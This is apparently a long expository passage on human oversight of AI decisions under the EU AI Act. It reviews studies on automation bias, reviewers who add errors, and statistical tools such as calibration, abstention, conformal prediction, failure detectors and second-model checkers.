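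Experiments also have weaknesses. Caseworkers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Caseworkers may also behave differently if wrong flags are much rarer or more common in daily work than in the test. Langer and colleagues warn that good studies need time and expertise, that results may not carry over to other settings, and that it is unclear how often the studies should be repeated after software updates or staff changes. Planting an error also requires a known right answer, which is often available for fraud but not for fairness, where reasonable definitions conflict.

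Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save small organisations some money. But a completed checklist is a weak reason to skip the experiment for a system that can stop the money someone needs for rent. The harmonised standard on oversight is still a draft. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

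### The objection that oversight protects bad systems

Some critics think oversight duties can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. He concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies give governments false confidence in flawed systems and shift the blame for harm to junior staff.

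One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score has to change some sentences to improve them, and there is no reason to use one that never does. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness, and judicial discretion did not resolve them. Green argues that an agency that expects staff to override an algorithm often should improve it or stop using it.

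The argument about blame is that an organisation can take credit when an AI system works and blame a member of staff when it does not. After a false face recognition match led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief called their work "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

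Supporters of oversight can answer that employers can remove the causes of many failures. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before deciding what would make it effective, and cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. Green counters that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is a serious problem if the caseworker has only the data the model used, but less serious if the caseworker can phone the claimant and learn why their working hours changed. A caseworker who has a fact the model lacked does not need to be better at prediction to check its output.

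Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. By this standard, the clerk who cannot hold back a letter is not at fault, but managers who could have changed the process may be. People in the clerk's position may see it similarly. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. A manager could still blame the clerk. The AI Act offers somewhat firmer protection, because an agency that had neglected its own duties under Article 26 would find it hard to blame its caseworkers before an authority.

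Green's criticism also applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that permits any algorithm as long as a person has the final say, because the Act also requires providers to meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. Green acknowledged that the 2021 proposal for the Act required assessments in advance, but objected that none of the policies he studied required evidence that people could work effectively with the algorithm before it was adopted. The final text only partly answers this objection. If oversight counts as a risk control that the provider must verify, as VDE's guide says, the provider needs some evidence that it works, but Article 14 does not explicitly require a trial with real caseworkers.

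Green would keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only if the public or an elected body approved. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already uses a similar process for surveillance technology. Green would leave decisions that need little discretion mostly to trustworthy algorithms, keep untrustworthy algorithms out of decisions that need a lot of discretion, and ban some uses, including police face recognition.

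Public approval for every high-risk system would be slow, and elected bodies can approve bad systems too. The demand for evidence is easier to defend, since a benefit agency could run a first trial with a few hundred old files. But Green is right that even perfect oversight would not fix an unjust policy, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits.

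## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Green wants agencies to show by experiment that their staff make better decisions with an algorithm. Researchers have run many such experiments, with mixed results. Some reviewers accept wrong advice, some reject good advice, and many do both. A benefit agency that has caseworkers check an accurate fraud model's output can therefore make more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone.

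### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output. For example, a caseworker might suspend a benefit because the risk score is high, even though a letter in the file explains the claimant's changing hours. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice without good reason, as when a caseworker cancels a correct flag because "a computer can't know my claimants".

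A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI does not reveal either problem. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a caseworker agrees with it 95% of the time. The caseworker may have overturned all the errors and nothing else, which leaves no wrong decisions. Or the caseworker may have accepted every error and overturned an equal number of correct outputs, which leaves 10% of decisions wrong.

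The same person can have both tendencies in different cases. People often follow advice that fits what they already believe and ignore advice that doesn't. A caseworker who thinks students cheat and pensioners don't may accept wrong flags on students and cancel correct flags on pensioners. Telling this caseworker to trust the model less might protect a few students, but more fraud by pensioners would get through. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the caseworker has to get better at telling right flags from wrong ones, which is what *d′* measures.

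### When a review adds errors

The effect of a review on the number of errors depends on three rates:

- *e*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects
- *o*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides

After the review, the error rate is

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

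Suppose an agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Human reviewers catch 40% of the errors but wrongly override 4% of the correct decisions. They correct 200 of the 500 errors, leaving 300, and introduce 380 new errors among the 9,500 correct decisions. That makes 680 errors, or 6.8%, so the agency would have made fewer errors without review.

The review breaks even when the reviewers spoil exactly as many decisions as they correct, which happens at *o* = *ec* ÷ (1 − *e*). In this example that is about 2.1%. The limit gets much stricter as the AI improves:

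| AI error rate | Highest wrongful override rate at which review does no harm, if reviewers catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10%, or 1 correct output in 10 |
| 5% | 2.1%, or about 1 in 48 |
| 1% | 0.4%, or about 1 in 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,500 |

The formula assumes that someone reviews every output and that overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. The second assumption holds for yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The table also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however good the AI is. But people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

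The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example, the review would be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were on average at least 1.9 times as harmful as the ones it added.

The choice of which outputs people review matters even more. The fraud model that screened a million people was 95% accurate, but 84% of its 59,000 flags were wrong. If caseworkers with the same catch and override rates reviewed only the flags, they would clear 19,800 honest people and let 380 fraudsters go. If they also reviewed the 941,000 people the model had cleared, they would find 200 more fraudsters but wrongly accuse 37,620 honest people. So an agency can't use the model's overall error rate in the formula if caseworkers see only the flags.

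### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on people who hire or lend for a living. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a proxy for work performance. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back, as a proxy for creditworthiness.

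The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The discriminatory models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and the fair ones did not. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports an accuracy of about 0.92 for the discriminatory models and about 0.85 for the fair ones. These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not use a separate test set. Only the top 30% of applicants counted as successes, so a model that always predicted failure would have had an accuracy of about 0.70.

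In one study, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. They earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a discriminatory one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

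The participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, and they rarely followed either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The AI did not improve their results:

| | Result of participants' own choices | Result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
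| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums solved | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Participants clearly lost money by ignoring the advice in lending, but they lost little by ignoring the fair model in hiring. The applicants it picked solved 61.2 sums on average, while the average applicant solved about 61. A model with an accuracy of 0.85 can evidently be of little help in choosing between two particular people.

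Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair models removed the preference for women, but not the preference for Germans. The discriminatory models, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The 55% figure supports this, and participants gave up most of the benefit of the models' predictions. But their shift towards the discriminatory models' preferences suggests that they had some automation bias too.

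*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found much stronger deference to AI advice. The researchers asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Names and club memberships signalled whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the work histories were of similar quality. They simulated the AI's advice so that they could control how biased it was.

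Across 1,526 scenarios, people with no AI or an unbiased one chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they did so up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe, meaning the AI recommended candidates from only one group, and that they also followed moderately biased advice. Some were influenced even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

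The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due largely to the tasks. In the European experiment, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants had their own reasons to choose one over another. In Washington, the candidates were about equally good, so nothing in a résumé contradicted the AI, and following it did not mean hiring someone worse. No single shortlist was an obvious mistake, and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices over many shortlists, which a recruiter handling one vacancy never does.

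*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that lists were fairer when the recruiters deliberated more.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Courts issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's review is usually the only check on the collector's claim. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

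Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4% they found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the company should have had to correct its papers first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had a major defect. People who review without AI can therefore also catch almost no errors.

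The Stanford team then built an AI assistant that checks seven requirements and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student received 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, which nearly halved the number of errors. The assistant helped most where students had to search through many pages. For example, it cut errors about the outstanding balance by 62%.

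The students also caught more defects overall with AI, but the numbers are small. They noticed 17 of the 18 cases in which the collector had asked for too much money, compared with 11 without AI. They also caught 9 of 11 major defects, up from 8, but their count for defects in the debtor's address fell from 13 of 19 to 12.

Some students relied on the assistant too much, accepting wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. This happened with several of the requirements, although the students still caught most of the AI's mistakes. They had a checklist and more time than court attorneys do. Attorneys with only four minutes might check the quotations less carefully or benefit more from the help. The team is planning a year-long study at the court.

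### Trials with physicians

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians diagnose written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Later trials were more favourable to physicians working with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 in a second trial by Goh's team made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who got the AI's opinion, whether before or after forming their own, did better than those with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. A review by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with AI outperform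 those without it on several diagnostic measures, though the studies vary widely and many have a substantial risk of bias.

These averages depend on the AI usually being right. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when it is systematically wrong by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Images highlighting what the biased model relied on recovered about two of those points, which was not statistically significant.

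*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports how physicians changed their minds after seeing an AI system's answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw the answer from the AI system, CORA, with excerpts from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether the excerpts supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

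The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers into wrong ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer about 65% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. This suggests moderate amounts of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, since pure automation bias would have pushed the rate of switching towards 100% and the rate of keeping right answers towards zero.

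Every physician answered alone first, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. The questions were also written, with no patient to examine.

### The objection that reviewers make good AI worse

If an AI system is more accurate than the people who check it, a hospital or agency might do better without the check. The skin study gives this objection strong support. From its counts one can work out how the physicians did as reviewers of CORA's answers:

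| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA's error rate was 12.5%. The physicians using it caught 34% of its errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where it was right, so the final error rate was 17.4%. They were much more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. Given the share of errors they caught, their review would have reduced the error rate only if they had ended up with a wrong answer in fewer than 4.8% of the cases CORA got right.

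CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. On a larger set of skin questions, the same system with GPT-5 answered 93% correctly. At that accuracy, physicians who caught 34% of the errors would lower overall accuracy if they wrongly overrode more than about 2.6% of the correct answers.

The wider evidence is similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining people and AI tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the people, and to raise it when the people were better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so people probably now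 hold it back in more tasks.

Judges may also lose much of the benefit of good predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes a simulation based on real bail decisions. Following a machine learning model could have reduced crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released many high-risk defendants because the current charge was minor, and jailed low-risk ones because the charge was serious.

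### Where review still helps

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on the task. In the Los Angeles study, averaged across requirements, the AI assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time, and students using it were right about 93.7% of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the students reduced accuracy. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the page and check the date in seconds, but a physician who doubts CORA's diagnosis has to solve the medical problem again, with the same knowledge that may have produced the wrong answer.

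Reviewers are also more useful when they know something the AI doesn't. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some judges did better than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendations. These judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges in the case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell what is relevant. The study covered only 62 judges, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

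The AI is not always a better predictor than the human reviewer. In the first randomised trial of risk scores in a real court, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not change significantly. A separate analysis found that the recommendations alone would have been harsher than the judges and produced more false positives, so removing the judges to improve accuracy would have made the decisions worse.

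The total number of errors can also be misleading, as with the ambulance calls. The physicians in the skin study caught 31 of CORA's errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases that CORA had gotten right. If the 31 had been missed cancers and the 67 unnecessary prescriptions for cream, the review would have been well worth it. The study does not report how serious each error was, but for the review to prevent as much harm as it caused, the errors the physicians caught would have to be, on average, about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they added.

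Most experiments also use an AI that is working as intended, so they do not measure how well reviewers notice a serious failure like that of Michigan's MiDAS. Its fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had played some part as when the computer decided alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but when most of a system's findings are wrong, even mediocre reviewers can prevent thousands of false accusations. An organisation can't know in advance that its system will never fail like this.

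Review has purposes besides accuracy, such as hearing the claimant's answer and deciding what to do about a correct flag, and these do not require a caseworker to second-guess every score. The agency could let caseworkers cancel a flag whenever they find a fact that the model lacked or got wrong, but ask a colleague to confirm a cancellation based only on a different impression of the same data. This would probably reduce wrongful overrides without taking away the claimant's hearing. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard an output, so the confirmation should be quick enough not to become an obstacle.

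The objection is therefore strongest where the AI is clearly more accurate, the reviewer sees only the same data and all errors are about equally serious. Routine review of every output is then hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. In many high-risk decisions, however, a claimant, patient or defendant can tell the reviewer something that isn't in the data.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors

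Giving reviewers evidence they can check is promising, but it can backfire. In the Los Angeles study, students who received AI advice with citations noticed 94% of the excessive claims, compared with 61% for students without AI. No group received the advice without citations, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

In the skin study, the citations seem to have both helped and misled physicians. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, but the difference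 is large. A plausible explanation is that many excerpts were about the right disease without proving the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that tell physicians whether a source establishes the answer or merely covers the same subject.

Useful evidence for a fraud flag would be the payslip or the two conflicting dates that raised the score. A general article about how fraudsters behave would make the flag look better supported without helping the caseworker check it.

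The evidence for training is weaker. The Washington participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group with an idea such as high status, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. This result covers only one kind of bias, and it may not last because it was measured immediately after the test. Warnings did not help in the European experiment, where participants followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which wrong advice from a language model made clinicians less accurate despite training in AI literacy. An agency should therefore not assume that reviewers will catch AI errors because they have taken a course on automation bias.

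To guard against automation bias, a reviewer can also make an independent judgment before seeing the AI's output, but none of these studies shows that this improves error-catching by a particular amount. All the physicians in the skin study answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

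Even so, recording a first judgment would help an agency measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they spoil correct outputs, the two rates it needs for the formula. A benefit agency, for example, could ask caseworkers to assess a sample of claims before they see the model's score, and then compare their first view, the model's output, the final decision and what later turned out to be true. The comparison would also give caseworkers feedback on their own performance and the AI's, which the professionals in the European experiment said they lacked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test whether such data would improve their decisions.

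## Detecting unreliable outputs before anyone acts on them

People who review every output of an accurate model may introduce more errors than they correct. They are likely to help more if they review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Software can pick out many of these before an agency stops a payment or a doctor starts a treatment, though it tends to miss errors that look like ordinary, confident outputs.

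### Wrong outputs, uncertain outputs, unfamiliar inputs and decline

An output is wrong if it does not match the facts, and uncertain if the model gives another answer almost the same probability. Wrong outputs are often uncertain too, but a fraud model can also be wrong without being uncertain, for example when it gives an honest claimant a 99% probability of fraud. If it gives a fraudster 51%, the output is right but uncertain.

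An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the data the model learned from. A model trained only on employees' claims may get a claim from a self-employed musician, and its output may be right by luck. A system is in decline if drift raises its error rate over time, even though each output still looks normal.

| Problem | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | A fact from another source, a plausibility rule or a second model |
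| Uncertain output | A calibrated confidence score |
| Unfamiliar input | A comparison with the training data |
| System in decline | Logs and audits covering many cases |

### Calibration

Many models attach a probability to each output. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. To check this, a provider can run the model on test cases with known answers, group the outputs by confidence and count the correct ones:

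| Confidence | Outputs | Correct if calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 590 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 740 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 860 |

This model is overconfident, especially in its most confident predictions. The provider can correct the percentages, for example by showing 86% wherever the model calculates 95%, and then test the correction on fresh cases. The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so the model gets no better at separating fraudulent cases from honest ones, but a caseworker can now treat its percentages as real probabilities.

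Calibration is different from accuracy. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 1% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated but can't help distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that neural networks can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and that calibration across a whole population can hide failures within groups. Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 1,000 people, all with 80% confidence. If it is right for 680 of 800 people in one group and 120 of 200 in another, it is right 80% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in the smaller group.

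### Abstention

Once confidence scores are reasonably reliable, a system can abstain when its confidence is low. The provider ranks test cases by confidence and chooses a cut-off. In use, the system issues outputs with confidence above the cut-off and passes the other cases to a person.

Suppose a system would make 10,000 decisions and get 500 wrong. The agency defers the least certain 20%, and these turn out to contain 300 of the errors:

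| | Cases | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without abstention | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Deferred to people | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Automated | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |

A system's coverage is the share of cases it still decides, here 80%, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 2.5%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives the formal definitions. If the agency had deferred 2,000 cases at random, it would have removed only about 100 errors, so using the confidence score lets caseworkers catch three times as many errors with the same number of reviews.

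The 2.5% excludes the deferred cases, so the error rate of the whole process also depends on how well people judge them. If caseworkers got 10% of those cases wrong, there would be 400 errors in total, or 4%. If they got 15% wrong, the agency would have hired reviewers for 2,000 cases without improving accuracy.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces this kind of abstention to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Chow's rule is to defer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If a wrong decision does €400 of damage and a review costs €20, the agency should defer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. The rule assumes that the reviewer gets the case right and that the model's scores are calibrated. If an overconfident model puts the chance of error at 4% when it is really 15%, cases that a person should see would not be deferred.

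*Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* simulates abstention for growths in the lung. The software would have cleared 38.8% of cases as benign without a radiologist, with 96.7% accuracy. In the less certain 41.7% that radiologists would review, its accuracy was 85.4%. The uncertainty score therefore separated easier cases from harder ones. However, the reported 0.3% rate of missed cancers in the automated group is hard to reconcile with the 96.7% accuracy, because every error in a group of benign predictions should be a missed cancer.

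### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set or range of answers, instead of a single one, that is wide enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains a simple version that sets the width using held-out data, which the provider did not use to train the model.

Suppose software estimates claimants' yearly income, and the agency wants a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time.

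1. The provider trains the model and holds back 99 other claimants whose income it knows.
2. It runs the model on these 99 people and records how far off each estimate is.
3. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold, say €1,500.
4. If the model estimates a new claimant's income at €18,000, the software reports a range of €16,500 to €19,500.

If the new claimant comes from the same population as the 99, the error for this person is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the threshold, so the range contains the true income. For *n* held-out cases, the threshold is the (1 − α)(*n* + 1)th smallest error, rounded up to a whole place. The guarantee is

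P(*Y* in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

Here *X* is what the software knows about the new claimant, *C*(*X*) is the range, *Y* is the true income and α is the accepted failure rate, 10% in this example. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces ranges too wide to be useful. For a yes-or-no question, the set may contain both "fraud" and "honest", in which case the system can abstain.

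The guarantee is an average over all the people the software might assess. Suppose 90% of claimants have steady jobs and their ranges are right 95% of the time, while 10% are students whose ranges are right only 45% of the time. The overall figure is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the ranges are wrong for most students. According to *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a provider cannot in general guarantee 90% for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

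In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of test results for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Standard conformal methods met their coverage target overall but fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and forecast target. For patients with more severe dementia, ranges with a 90% coverage target contained the true results at only 33 of 40 visits. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race met the target on average, although people aged 80 or over were about five percentage points short.

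A separate threshold for each group is the obvious remedy, but small groups have too few held-out cases to set one reliably. A 95% target requires at least 19 cases per group, because with 18, a range set by the largest error would cover a new patient only 18 times in 19. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate thresholds reduced coverage from 96% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues raised it to 93% by pooling more data and never letting a group's range be narrower than the general one. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) points out that other group-specific methods often produce much wider ranges, which are of little use to a doctor if they include almost every possible result.

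### Unfamiliar inputs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the conformal guarantee also fails if the population changes and new cases no longer resemble the held-out ones, and that neural networks can be confidently wrong about inputs far from their training data. Software that classifies tumours by their DNA can, in rare cases, give a confident answer for a tumour type absent from its training data, according to *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*. Its confidence only compares the types it learned, all of which are wrong in such a case.

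To detect unfamiliar inputs, a provider can measure how far a new case lies from the training examples. It can also train several networks and compare their outputs, because networks that agree on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, tested conformal prediction and detection of unfamiliar inputs on software that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. With a coverage target of 95%, their system abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four, down from 14, partly because of other improvements to the model. The researchers then mixed in an equal number of slides that the software was not built for, such as healthy lung tissue. Coverage dropped to 48%, because neither cancer type is the right answer for healthy tissue. Screening out unfamiliar slides first raised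 it to 93%. But to catch 98% of the unfamiliar slides, the detector also had to reject 13% of the slides that the software could have handled.

Detectors differ a great deal in quality. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, compared six of them on software that a Texas cancer centre already uses to outline the liver on CT scans. Three specialists judged the outlines for 400 patients and found 13 that needed major corrections. The reported rates imply these approximate counts for four of the detectors:

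| Detector | Failures caught, out of 13 | False alarms, out of 387 good outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence score | 7 | 77 |
| Spread of five networks' predictions | 10 | 143 |
| Overlap between the five outlines | 11 | 89 |
| Match between the edges of the five outlines | 13 | 46 |

With the best detector, staff would have needed to check about 59 scans instead of 400 to find every failure. It also caught all five failures in a second test on 100 patients from other hospitals, though it raised more false alarms there. Still, a detector that catches 18 out of 18 failures could miss up to about 15% in the long run. Bennett and colleagues invented this detector themselves. They needed 52 known failures from another 400 patients to set the detectors' thresholds, and the centre might have to find failures by hand again after an update to the liver software.

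Plain confidence did badly in this test, but it is often hard to beat. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations found that more elaborate methods rarely detect wrong outputs better, and a comparison on medical images found no single best score. A hospital therefore has to test detectors on its own system's failures rather than choose one by reputation.

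### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check is a fixed rule that an input or output must satisfy. A benefit agency could hold back any flag based on a working week of more than 168 hours, an employment date before the claimant's birth, or an empty field. A hospital could block a dose above the maximum for the patient's weight.

Rules like these are inexpensive, don't depend on what the model learned, and make it easy for staff to see why one was triggered. A rule blocking fraud findings on incomplete files could have stopped the accusations that Michigan's MiDAS made without all the necessary information. But a rule catches only the errors its author anticipated. If someone types 38 working hours instead of 28, a limit on weekly hours won't catch the mistake because both numbers are plausible.

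### A second model as checker

An agency can also have a second model check the first. This helps only if the checker gets different cases wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models judge 1,000 false statements, and one accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, they accept about five of the same statements. If the weaker model accepts every false statement that the better one accepts, that number is 50. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the checker's accuracy alone does not determine how much protection it gives.

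Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 language models by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. It averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, those values would mean about 29 and 22 shared errors, compared with the five expected from independent models. In the actual tests, switching to a different family reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With a second way of reading the models, switching slightly increased shared errors. An agency would usually gain more from a more accurate checker than from one in a different family.

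Models with similar training probably err together because they pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may still err together.

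Adding more checkers does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found that they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84% on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 91%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

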